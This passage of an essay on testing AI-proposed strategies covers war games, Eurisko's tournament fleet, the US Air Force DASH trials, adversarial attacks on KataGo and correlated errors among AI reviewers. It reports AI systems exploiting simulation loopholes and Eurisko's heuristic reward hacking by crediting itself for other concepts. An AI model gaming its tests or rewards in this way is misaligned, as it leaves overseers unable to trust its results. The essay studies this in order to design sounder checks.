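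Van Riper had complained to Kernan during the exercise and afterwards gave six copies of his report to the command's leaders, who never responded. The public learned of his objections through a leaked email. A National Security Archive researcher requested the report in 2013, and the Pentagon took 11 years to release part of it (National Security Archive, 2024). Sims, by contrast, had been able to write to the president.

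### When the doubters are right

Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, argues that new methods can make an army worse, which is a reason not to conclude from Sims and Reeves that institutions should trust innovators more. He developed the argument the following year in his article "Dangerous Changes". His main example is British tank warfare between the world wars, when Britain and Germany both found new ways to use tanks. The German army combined them with infantry and artillery, while the British built armoured brigades that consisted almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with virtually no help. The British brigades did badly in North Africa in 1941 and 1942.

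According to Kuo, the danger is greatest when a military has growing commitments and shrinking resources. It gambles on a new method that promises to do more with less, and frees resources for it by cutting older methods before it has good evidence that the new one works. In war it discovers that the new method is not enough on its own, that the enemy can exploit the gaps left by the old ones, and that its troops have to relearn what they had given up. A new method improves a military only if it adds more fighting power than the military loses by adopting it. Kuo (2022) concludes in his dissertation that the abilities a military loses may matter as much as those it gains.

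A test that measures only the new method will miss this kind of loss. If a hospital tries an AI's plan for its emergency department, it should also ask what the plan replaces, and whether staff could still run the old system if the new one failed. Managers short of money and staff will be especially drawn to a plan that is supposed to do more with less, and according to Kuo, they most need to wait for evidence.

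Waiting may also be less harmful than it seems. The Signal (2025) summarises an argument by Matthew Tattar of the US Naval War College that rivals copy and counter new technology so fast that the benefit of having it first soon fades. If that is generally true, the fear of falling behind is a weak reason to skip a test, although even a brief advantage could decide a short war.

Histories of innovation contain few cases like Kuo's, partly because of how scholars choose what to study. Grissom found that scholars in the field had tacitly come to define an innovation as a change that made an armed force more effective, so harmful changes didn't count. Rosen looked for clear cases of bad innovation in the American military and reported that he found none. Posen had warned, in a passage that the Army War College's War Room quotes, that neither innovation nor stagnation is good in itself, but in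 most of his cases, too, innovation was beneficial.

Ideas that deserved rejection leave even less trace. Suppose an office receives 100 unusual proposals, of which ten are good. It accepts five good ones and five bad ones, and rejects the other 90. Historians later write only about the ten good ideas. Someone who reads all ten histories will think the office was wrong half the time, although it judged 90 of the 100 proposals correctly. Accepting everything would have added five good ideas and 85 bad ones. The case of Sims can therefore show how a biased test led to a false rejection, but no collection of such cases can show how often experts wrongly reject ideas.

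### What an institution can copy

The safest lesson is to separate the people who judge a test from those who would gain or lose by its result. In the hospital, neither the company that sells the AI nor the manager whose roster it would replace should decide where to run the trial or what counts as success. But both should see the design in advance, because each will look for faults the other would miss. Before the Bureau ran its test on land, Sims could have told it what was wrong with testing there.

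Independence matters most when a result needs interpretation. Roosevelt put the method's chief advocate in charge of target practice, but this apparent conflict of interest mattered less than it might have because anyone could count the holes in a target. In Millennium Challenge, the outcome depended on who decided whether each missile would have hit.

An appeal needs to go to someone outside the office that ran the test. Sims succeeded because he was stubborn and Roosevelt liked such letters, and an institution shouldn't rely on either. Anyone who can name a specific way the test differed from real use could be given the right to a second hearing. Sims would have qualified, and so would Kernan, who had good grounds to object to where the simulation had put his ships. The remedy in both cases would have been another trial under better conditions. The navy between the wars could be relaxed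 about disputed results because it ran another exercise almost every year, whereas Millennium Challenge was too big to repeat.

Career incentives are harder to arrange. Rosen's work suggests that people will put years into developing a new method only if its success would advance their careers. But the method shouldn't be judged by anyone whose career depends on its success or its failure. It would help to assess testers on whether they reported accurately, including when the result was unwelcome, as Van Riper's was.

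These cases are few and nearly all from one country, and historians chose them because something memorable happened. None of them shows that the conditions are enough, or even that each is necessary.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Officials could have questioned Sims, who knew why continuous-aim fire worked, which part of the American gear was at fault, and why a test on land was misleading. An AI can explain its plan too, but the explanation may not describe how it actually arrived at the plan. Officials could also have gone to see the method in use, while an AI may propose a plan that nobody has ever carried out.

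Sims, a lieutenant, also risked his career by going over the heads of his superiors to the president, so his persistence was some evidence that he believed his own figures. If an AI submitted 13 reports, or 13,000, that would not be evidence of belief, because it can produce them with very little effort and has no career to risk. Sims also had to answer for the results for six years after the navy adopted the method. When a plan comes from an AI, the institution has to decide in advance which people will answer for it, and those people then have a stake in the plan even if they had none before.

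Appeals would also work differently, because a person would have to appeal on the AI's behalf and might not understand its plan well enough to notice that a test was unfair. If a system produces hundreds of proposals a week, senior officials can't hear an appeal on each one, so the institution would have to save appeals for plans that could bring large benefits and that failed for a reason someone can dispute.

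The largest difference may be how thoroughly an AI can search the test for weaknesses. Van Riper had only a few days to find the gaps in the exercise, and by Kernan's account he did not cause the fault that left the fleet exposed. An AI trained by reinforcement learning could fight the same simulated battle millions of times. If the ships' defences were switched off in the simulation, training would favour attacks that worked only for that reason, even if everyone who ran the test was impartial.

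## Testing a strategy in simulations and war games

A program that searches a simulated battle for weak points may find ones that exist only in the simulation. This happened as early as 1981, when a program called Eurisko designed the winning fleet for a war-gaming tournament. Institutions still have good reason to test strategies in simulations, because the alternative is often to rely on opinion or to try the plan for real.

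A simulation uses a model, usually run on a computer, to work out what would happen if someone carried out a plan. In a war game, such as those the US Navy played between the world wars, people make the decisions for each side. Both let an institution test a plan repeatedly under different conditions without hurting anyone.

A simulation's result always depends on its assumptions. A hospital could simulate its emergency department, using guesses about how many patients arrive and how long each takes to treat, to see whether a new roster would leave patients waiting at three in the morning. If the roster fails even with optimistic guesses, managers can reject it with some confidence, but a success shows only that the roster would work if the guesses are right.

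Running a simulation more often removes luck from the result but leaves the model's errors in place. If a plan wins a share $p$ of $n$ simulated battles, the usual margin of error from chance alone is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a plan that wins 60 per cent of the time, the margin of error in the measured win rate is about ten percentage points after 100 simulated battles and one point after 10,000. Running more battles averages out random events, but it does not correct a wrong rule in the model, which is present in every run. After 10,000 battles the institution knows very precisely how the plan performs in the model, but it may have learned nothing more about how the plan would perform outside it.

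### Eurisko's fleet

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote the program Eurisko to discover heuristics, rules of thumb that make a search more likely to find something good. He tried it on several subjects, including the science-fiction game Traveller. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes a Traveller tournament in which each player designed a fleet of warships on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits and then fought the other players' fleets.

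In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat explains why the game suited a program. Fleet design decided most battles, and tactics hardly mattered. Each ship had about 50 features with roughly ten options each, which gives about $10^{50}$ possible designs. Few people had explored far from the obvious ones.

Lenat started Eurisko with a conventional fleet of 20 large, fairly fast ships, each carrying one enormous gun. Eurisko changed the fleet at random, simulated a battle between two versions and compared the winner with the loser. It then proposed several rules that could each explain the difference, such as "more armour is better", and discarded any that earlier battles contradicted. If several rules remained, it designed new fleets that followed one rule and broke the other, and simulated battles between them. It used the surviving rules to guide the next round of changes.

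The program ran for 1,300 hours, and each battle took between two and 30 minutes. Johnson puts the total at about 10,000 battles, which fits Lenat's figures if the average battle took about eight minutes.

The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and destroyed only five, but still outnumbered its opponent 81 to 15. After four exchanges, it had 46 ships and the opponent had one. The tournament's designers, who wrote the rules, had modelled the game on a computer and wrongly concluded that about 20 giant ships would be best.

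Some of the design exploited quirks in those rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit cut the crew to 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

Eurisko found another trick by accident. In one simulated battle, an otherwise terrible fleet could not lose because the enemy had no weapon able to hit its tiny, very agile lifeboat. Eurisko made it a rule to include such a ship. In the 1981 final, Lenat pointed out to his opponent that the rules would let a losing fleet withdraw behind the lifeboat, repair everything and restart the battle any number of times. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered without fighting.

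Lenat acknowledged that the program had mostly found "unrealistic loopholes" and that few of its findings would apply to real ships. This did not matter in the tournament, where the rules decided who won, as they do in Go. But an admiral who treated the same 10,000 battles as evidence about naval warfare would have concluded that every ship should carry two spare sailors. Another 10,000 battles under the same rules would have made the admiral more confident without testing whether the rules matched real warfare.

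Changing the rules was much more informative. For 1982 the organisers banned repairs during a battle, and according to Johnson they announced the final rules only a week or so beforehand. Many of Eurisko's best designs became illegal or useless, but one of its more general heuristics still worked: the best choice is usually near an extreme but not at it. Eurisko used this heuristic to design a fast fleet with no armour, nearly the opposite of the first, and Lenat won again. Experienced players had jeered at both fleets and wrongly expected them to lose, though they were probably right that neither made sense as a navy.

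An institution can check whether a plan relies on a quirk of the simulation by changing the simulation's rules and running the plan again. If the plan stops working when casualties are rounded differently, it depended on the old rounding method. The institution has better reason to trust a plan that still works after many such changes, although all the versions of the simulation may still share a mistake that nobody thought to vary.

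### How much of the win was Eurisko's

Lenat read Eurisko's results about every 12 hours, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He divided the credit for the win "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko" and thought neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them, while he recognised the importance of the rest and caught errors that would have wasted a lot of time.

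Lenat caught at least one case of reward hacking this way. Eurisko scored each heuristic by how valuable it had been, and he noticed one whose score kept rising. Johnson explains that the heuristic raised its score without doing anything useful, by finding the most valuable new concepts in the program's memory and entering its own name as their creator.

Nearly all of this comes from Lenat, who had an interest in making the program look good and kept its source code private. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding the code in 2023 in a Stanford archive, where Lenat's files had been password-protected until his death. Another enthusiast has since run it with almost no changes. This shows that the program existed and works, but not how much of the fleet it designed.

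Some Traveller players also doubt parts of the Eurisko story. In *Eurisko and TCS*, Pete asked other players for the design of the 1982 fleet. None could supply it, although a magazine had printed the 1981 design. Another player pointed out that no rule matches the popular story that the fleet destroyed its own damaged ships to avoid a penalty. A third thought that Lenat came up with one of the fleet's cleverest features, fuel tanks that it dropped before battle.

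Pete also thinks Lanchester's law explains much of the 1981 win. If every ship can fire at every enemy ship, a fleet's strength grows with the square of its numbers, because each extra ship adds firepower and also gives the enemy one more ship to sink. In the typical battle, each of the opponent's large ships sank about 14 times as many enemies in the first exchange as each of Eurisko's did. But Eurisko had 4.8 times as many ships, and the square of 4.8 is about 23, which is more than 14. A reviewer could have checked this reasoning before the tournament, and it doesn't depend on how the game counts crews.

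### A game built from battle reports

The Royal Navy, by contrast, built a war game from what had happened at sea. In January 1942 it set up the Western Approaches Tactical Unit in Liverpool to study how German submarines, or U-boats, attacked merchant convoys. Gilbert Roberts, an officer who had left the navy because of ill health, ran the unit with a staff of Wrens, members of the Women's Royal Naval Service. Admiral Percy Noble, who commanded the convoy escorts, gave Roberts the top floor of his headquarters and told Roberts not to bother him with the unit's work.

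*The Wargame That Revealed a Nazi U-Boat Tactic* (Parkin, 2020) gives the popular version of what followed. Roberts and his staff used the official reports to restage the previous month's battle around convoy HG.76. They laid out 48 model ships in 12 columns on the floor and moved them in two-minute steps along the courses the real ships had taken. One of the sunken ships, *Annavore*, had been in the middle of the convoy, which was hard to explain if U-boats fired from outside it, as most people believed.

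Roberts telephoned Max Horton, the admiral in charge of British submarines, who said he would certainly have attacked from inside the convoy. That night Roberts and two Wrens, Jean Laidlaw and Janet Okell, tried out ways for a U-boat to get in. Only an approach on the surface from behind, where lookouts rarely checked, fitted the reports. They then looked for a countermeasure and found that escorts that closed around the convoy and swept in triangles could detect the U-boat after it dived. Laidlaw named the manoeuvre Raspberry. Noble watched a demonstration the next morning, changed his mind and promised to send the tactic to the fleet within 24 hours.

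In this account, the game had to reproduce a real battle before anyone used it to judge a new tactic, a check that Eurisko's simulation lacked. This check exposed a false assumption when one sinking did not fit. Noble could also follow every move and ask about it. But he saw Raspberry succeed against a U-boat that behaved exactly as the tactic's inventors expected, so he had better evidence that the tactic made sense than that it would work.

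The popular version may also be wrong. Carlson (2025), in *Western Approaches Tactical Unit*, traces it to memoirs that Roberts wrote more than 20 years later, in poor health and with a failing memory. According to Carlson, Raspberry took more than a month to develop, and escorts first used it in May 1942. He considers it a modified version of Frederic Walker's Buttercup manoeuvre. Walker had commanded the escorts of HG.76. Carlson also finds from German records that Roberts was mistaken about how U-boats attacked, for example in believing that they fired from inside the convoy and then dived.

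Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025), in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, disagree on that last point. They write that the most successful U-boat commanders preferred to slip inside a convoy and fire at close range, and they call the unit's tactics highly effective. But they cite the same two books on the unit's work that Carlson says depend on the memoirs, so their praise does little to confirm the story independently.

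Carlson suspects that some games were unfair, too. In a famous one, Horton played the submarine and lost to Okell five times in a row. Carlson thinks Roberts, who was adjudicating, skewed the results, and notes that Horton's biographer tells the story differently. If Carlson is right, the unit had the same weakness as Millennium Challenge, in that the person who ruled on each move wanted a particular outcome.

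Nobody can say with confidence how many ships the unit saved. The Allies sank 42 U-boats in May 1943, and Germany temporarily withdrew the rest, but Lloyd and colleagues credit this to years of gradual improvement in escort numbers, weapons, sensors, training, tactics and air cover. To measure the unit's contribution, a historian would need to compare convoys whose escorts used its tactics with similar convoys whose escorts did not, which is hard because everything else was changing too. The navy replaced Raspberry with another manoeuvre in May 1943.

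The case for the unit's teaching is stronger. About 5,000 officers took its one-week course between 1942 and 1945, and most of those commanding escorts were reservists or volunteers with no formal education in hunting submarines. Carlson calls the staff experts at the game and not at the real thing, but rates them as extremely effective trainers. A war game can therefore be worth running after an institution has approved a strategy, even if it was poor evidence for approving it. The people who have to carry out an unfamiliar plan can practise it together and find out which parts confuse them.

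### When the opponent changes tactics

British scientists also used mathematics to decide how large a convoy should be. Suppose the navy can send its merchant ships and escorts as four small convoys or one large one. The large convoy covers four times the area of a small one, but its perimeter is only twice as long. It has four times the escorts, and therefore twice as many per mile of perimeter, so a U-boat has about half the chance of getting through. Once inside, a U-boat sinks about the same number of ships however many are there. A merchant ship is therefore safer in the large convoy.

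This reasoning is sound as long as U-boats try to get inside the convoy. Two Royal Navy studies considered what would happen if U-boats stayed outside in groups and fired long-range torpedoes at the convoy as a whole. The density of escorts would then offer much less protection, and a large, dense convoy would be easier to hit.

Lloyd and colleagues tested this tactic in a computer simulation adjusted to match two real convoys from the winter of 1942–43, and found that it would have sunk far more ships. Germany never adopted the tactic, so the simulation had to predict a kind of battle that never happened. Records of real attacks can show how far a torpedo runs and how often it hits, but not how the Allies would have responded, perhaps by going back to smaller convoys. A plan that an AI has optimised against one kind of opponent has the same problem, and the institution should at least find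 out which of the opponent's habits the plan depends on.

### The US Air Force trials

The US Air Force has tested AI-written plans in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the second and third trials of 2025, six companies and a military software team built planning tools in about two weeks. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, tried the tools in simulated combat in Las Vegas.

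The second trial, DASH-2, involved matching weapons and aircraft to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff produced three courses of action (alternative plans) in about 16 minutes. The AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, about 400 times as fast per plan. But not all of the AI's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather, and Claude attributed them to the short time the developers had.

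The official account is more positive. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the tools were about as accurate as people, and that one change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Both accounts can be true if the human plans also contained many errors.

The speed makes the plans hard to check. Henley also reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour. If 70 per cent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be faulty, and an officer would need 100 hours to spend one minute on each solution. In practice, a program would have to do most of the sorting, and any loophole in it would affect which plans the officer saw.

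DASH-3 produced the most striking figures. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best AI tool took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of its plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard. The comparison favours the AI because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Henley doesn't say how many plans were rated or who rated them. If the tool had produced 30 plans and 29 were viable, its true rate could plausibly be as low as 83 per cent.

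Richards and Arrington (2026) add in *The Machine Staff* that the 97 per cent came from a single company, which had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written material into usable data before giving its software the problem. A headquarters at war would have to do that work itself or use a tool that could handle the unprepared material.

Weather was also missing from most of the simulation. Staff added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Since the errors the general described in DASH-2 involved sensors and weather, DASH-3 was a poor test of whether the developers had fixed them.

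As Richards and Arrington explain the term, a viable plan could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces, but it need not be a good plan. A tool that offered 100 slight variations on one timid plan could score 100 per cent, even though a clever enemy might defeat them all in the same way. One officer who took part described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions", useful as a place to start.

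The trials also had a conflict of interest. The same squadron hosted them and entered the military software team, and the published results come from officials who run the programme and from the Air Force's public affairs staff. None of this makes the human figure of 48 per cent any better. If more than half of the plans that trained people wrote under pressure would not have worked, an overseer can't assume that a human plan is the safe choice.

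The trials in 2026 were harder. In May the Air Force linked three tools from different developers. The first suggested what could be done about a target, the second chose the weapon or other capability, and the third wrote the plan. Linking tools can compound their errors. If each were right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would be right only 73 per cent of the time.

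In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), an officer said the team could complete five or six tasks in the time that one had taken a week earlier. Some of that gain may have come from a week's practice. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes the research lead as seeing a "remarkable increase" in the number and quality of plans in the second week, but by then the developers had also adjusted their tools to suit the officers in that exercise. A fairer test would use new officers and a new scenario.

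Another DASH trial followed in July. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes ambiguous problems with no perfect answer and says future trials will continue to use game theory, the mathematics of choosing when the result depends on what others choose. Neither this account nor those of the May trial give a viability rate to compare with the 97 per cent. Such a rate would matter less for problems like these, because the difficulty is choosing between plans that are all viable.

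*How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports a senior official's prediction that AI will transform war games. Faster games would let staff try many more plans, but they wouldn't protect against a bad rule, as Eurisko's 10,000 battles showed.

### What happens when people carry out the ideas

Even careful ratings of a plan can change once somebody tries it. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* compared the ratings of ideas from humans and AI before and after researchers carried them out. Si and colleagues assigned the ideas to researchers at random, and each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

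Reviewers at first preferred the AI ideas. Once the ideas had been turned into finished papers, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and their lead disappeared. Some drop was expected in both groups, since it is easier to find fault with a finished paper than with a proposal. The simplest explanation for the larger drop is that the AI ideas had seemed better as proposals than they were.

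These were language-processing research projects, and the models that proposed the ideas are now old, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a hospital's roster or a military plan. The study is still a reason to be careful with any test in which people only imagine the results, including a war game where an umpire decides what would probably have happened. The researchers who did the projects ran into obstacles that the first reviewers had not imagined, and a simulation built on those reviewers' beliefs would have missed the same obstacles.

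### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose an institution receives 1,000 proposals from an AI and 10 per cent of them are good. It runs each through a simulation that passes 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones.

| | Good proposals | Bad proposals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Fail | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 270 proposals that pass, 90 are good, so a pass raises the chance that a proposal is good from one in ten to one in three. Most proposals that pass are still bad, even though the test seems accurate, because there are nine times as many bad proposals as good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones pass. A fail is much more informative, since only ten of the 730 proposals that fail are good, or about 1.4 per cent.

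The same calculation works for any test. If $g$ is the share of proposals that are good, and the test passes a share $a$ of the good ones and $b$ of the bad ones, then

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{ga}{ga+(1-g)b}$$

When good proposals are rare, the best way to improve the test is to make it pass fewer bad ones. If it passed every good proposal but just as many bad ones as before, a proposal that passed would have a 36 per cent chance of being good, hardly better than before. If it still passed 90 per cent of the good ones but only 5 per cent of the bad ones, the chance would be about 67 per cent.

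An AI that trains on the simulation raises $b$, the share of bad plans that pass. The institution may have measured its 20 per cent on plans written by people, who were not searching for faults in the software. Bad plans from an AI that has practised against the simulation millions of times will pass far more often. If 60 per cent of them pass, the chance that a passing plan is good drops to one in seven. If 90 per cent pass, the chance is one in ten, the same as without the test.

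The institution has to measure $b$ on the kind of plan it will receive. It could take plans that the same AI produced by training on the simulation, have people investigate a random sample by other means, and estimate $b$ from the share of bad ones that had passed the simulation. It could also run old plans that failed in real use through the simulation, including some that failed for reasons its designers did not foresee. A second simulation helps if it doesn't share the first one's faults.

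The share of good proposals matters as much as the test. If reviewers have weeded out enough bad plans that half of those left are good, a pass in the original simulation raises the chance that a plan is good from 50 to 82 per cent. The managers might try a new roster for one night on a one-in-three chance that it is good, if they can easily go back to the old one, but few would close a ward on the same odds.

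## Searching for hidden failures and cross-checking

A simulation usually tests a plan in situations that its designers chose or that come up by chance, so a plan can succeed many times and still have a serious flaw. If a flaw shows up in one ordinary game out of a million, testers have only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it in 10,000 games, but an opponent who knows about it can steer towards it in every game. To find such flaws first, an institution can use adversarial testing, a deliberate search for situations in which a strategy or system fails. It can also use other AI systems to check the plan, although they may miss the same flaws.

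### How a weak player beat KataGo

In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues set out to beat KataGo, a Go program that already played better than any human (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). They froze KataGo and trained a separate program, the attacker, to win against it, instead of relying on self-play. The attacker started from random play and faced stronger and stronger versions of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of KataGo could, but it had no access to the numbers inside the network.

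The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker.

The new attacker found a deeper flaw. KataGo misjudged large groups of stones that loop around and connect back to themselves, so the attacker was able to capture them. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and training it took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

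Yet this attacker was a poor Go player that lost even to amateurs. A tournament would have ranked it far below KataGo, so an institution that chose its testers by general ability would not have picked it. People could also learn the attacker's strategy. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) reports that Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, beat KataGo, and Wang and colleagues found that human experts could beat it consistently without a computer's help.

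In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, attributes this weakness to how rarely looped groups appeared in training. The network therefore evaluated them by patterns that work for ordinary groups. People can be fooled by looped groups too, but they usually catch on after a few examples. Millions of games of self-play had given KataGo a superb record but little practice with these groups.

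### What the repairs achieved

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to repair the flaw. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to add hand-made examples of looped groups to its training. The second was to run nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. The third was to build a new Go program around a transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's.

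| Repair | Result against the original attacker | Result against a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made examples | No losses | Lost up to 92 per cent of games |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Lost a few per cent of games at most | Lost up to 90 per cent |
| Transformer network | Lost 2.5 per cent | Lost 78 per cent |

The programs searched to different depths in these games, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Deeper search sometimes helped the defender. One attacker won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round version at a moderate search depth but only 4 per cent at a greater depth. Another attacker still won 42 per cent at an even greater depth.

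Every repair looked successful against the original attacker, so an institution that repeated only its old test would have declared the problem solved. But a new attacker could beat the repaired program using less than 5 per cent of the computing that went into that program. One new attacker found an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo gave away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing.

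In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues later combined the two kinds of network and cut the attack's chance of success from 70 to 24 per cent. They measured this on 24 games supplied by the original researchers. The new design has not yet been put to the harder test of playing an attacker trained to beat it.

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the research problem is "still unsolved" because there are too many variations to cover with examples. KataGo has since adopted a transformer network of its own. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that the new network misreads complicated fights less often, but includes no test against a trained attacker. A user's post on 凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), reports that the Chinese champion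 Ke Jie told a livestream audience in August 2026 that people could beat the strongest programs by deliberately playing chaotic moves. The post names no program version, so it is weak evidence about the newest KataGo.

### Hill and Blair's two checks

Searching a plan for hidden failures takes time, and a commander in battle may have very little. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill, who teaches at the US Army War College, and Blair, an Army officer, consider a commander who receives a plan from an AI and cannot understand why it should work (Hill and Blair, 2025). They think the most creative plans will be the hardest to understand, and that nobody could verify an AI's explanation fast enough in battle. But a commander who rejects every plan they can't understand may lose to an enemy who accepts such plans.

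They therefore propose giving the same problem to several AIs built by different teams, perhaps with different algorithms or training data. If the AIs produce matching plans, the commander has some reason to trust the result and can act, which they call calibration by consensus. In calibration by disagreement, people investigate when the plans differ, because the difference may reveal a bias or faulty data.

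Both ideas come from artillery. Gun crews fire only when separate calculations of where to aim agree within a set tolerance. They also expect their first shots to miss, so they watch where the shells land and correct their aim before firing in earnest.

The analogy works well for simple errors. If one AI has misread a map, another will probably give a different answer, and someone can look for the cause. But an aiming problem has essentially one right answer, while a campaign may have several good plans, so two excellent AIs could disagree because each found a different one. If only one AI finds a brilliant plan, waiting for the others to match it means losing that plan. Asking the other AIs to look for faults in it would make more sense than asking them for plans of their own.

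Correcting an AI's errors requires comparing its answers with the truth. Comparing two AIs with each other shows only how far apart their answers are. If people adjust the AIs until they agree, both may end up equally far from the truth.

Hill and Blair open with a case from the American Civil War. In 1863 Ulysses Grant planned to take Vicksburg from the rear by marching his army deep into enemy territory without a secure supply line. His subordinate William Sherman thought the plan would put Grant exactly where the enemy wanted him. Sherman followed orders anyway, and the city fell. Hill and Blair use the case to argue that people can trust a plan they think is wrong if they have good reason to trust its author.

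Vicksburg is an awkward example to cite in support of checking by consensus. Two able generals looked at the same problem and disagreed, so the rule would have halted the plan for an investigation. Sherman relied on what he had learned about Grant by serving with him, and an overseer may have no comparable experience with an AI. Sherman was also obeying an order, whereas an overseer has to decide whether to give one. Vicksburg is famous because the gamble worked. To know how often such gambles deserve trust, we would also need to count the generals who cut their own supply lines and lost.

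### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between AIs is less informative when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose two AI reviewers each pass 90 per cent of good proposals and 20 per cent of bad ones, like the simulation in the earlier example, and 100 of 1,000 proposals are good. A pass from one reviewer raises the chance that a proposal is good from 10 to 33 per cent. A pass from the second adds less the more often that reviewer repeats the first one's verdict.

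| How often the second AI repeats the first | Good proposals that pass both | Bad proposals that pass both | Chance that a proposal passing both is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 81 | 36 | 69 per cent |
| Half the time | About 86 | 108 | 44 per cent |
| Always | 90 | 180 | 33 per cent |

If the second AI always repeats the first, the institution learns nothing from it. But requiring proposals to pass two independent checks rejects more good ones, 19 of the 100 instead of ten.

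An institution can estimate the overlap by giving both AIs plans that it already knows are bad. If each passes a share $b$ of them and the second repeats the first a share $c$ of the time, the share that passes both is

$$cb+(1-c)b^2$$

If $b$ is 20 per cent, two independent reviewers would both pass 4 per cent of the bad plans. If the actual reviewers both pass 12 per cent, $c$ is one half, and the middle row of the table applies.

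Go shows that systems developed separately can still make the same errors. According to Tseng and colleagues, the attack on looped groups also worked against five other programs: ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. Different teams had built them, but probably in similar ways. If a commander had used all six programs to check whether such a group was safe, they might well have given the same wrong answer.

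Language models' errors also overlap a lot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models answering harder questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

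Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more mistakes, so choosing different suppliers should help somewhat. But Kim and colleagues also found that the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even across different companies and designs. An institution that picks the best AI from each company may therefore get less independence than it expects.

This matters for forecasts as well, on which most strategies depend. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If $n$ forecasters have equally large errors with correlation $r$, their average is worth as much as the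 average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent forecasters. For three models with a correlation of 0.77, this comes to about 1.2. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above 1.3.

Some of this overlap is unavoidable. When an event with a 10 per cent chance happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. But the average squared error of the human forecasters in Spiro's data was only about half that of the best model, which means much of the models' error was not bad luck. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, so averaging their forecasts would have kept that bias.

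In a more recent test, reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. Weaker models may also have lowered the vote's accuracy, so shared errors need not explain the whole gap.

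At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, though. Voting could not identify the right model, but someone who looked into the disagreements might have. This is some support for Hill and Blair's advice to investigate when AIs differ, and a reason to be more cautious about acting when they agree. But exam questions have known answers and only a few options, so an institution can't use these figures to estimate how often its own AIs would approve the same bad strategy.

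The best second check is often of a different kind from the first. A hospital that asks a second language model about its new roster may get an answer that repeats the first model's mistake. A simulation based on the hospital's own records, or a nurse who has worked the night shift, is less likely to miss the same problems.

### AI systems as reviewers

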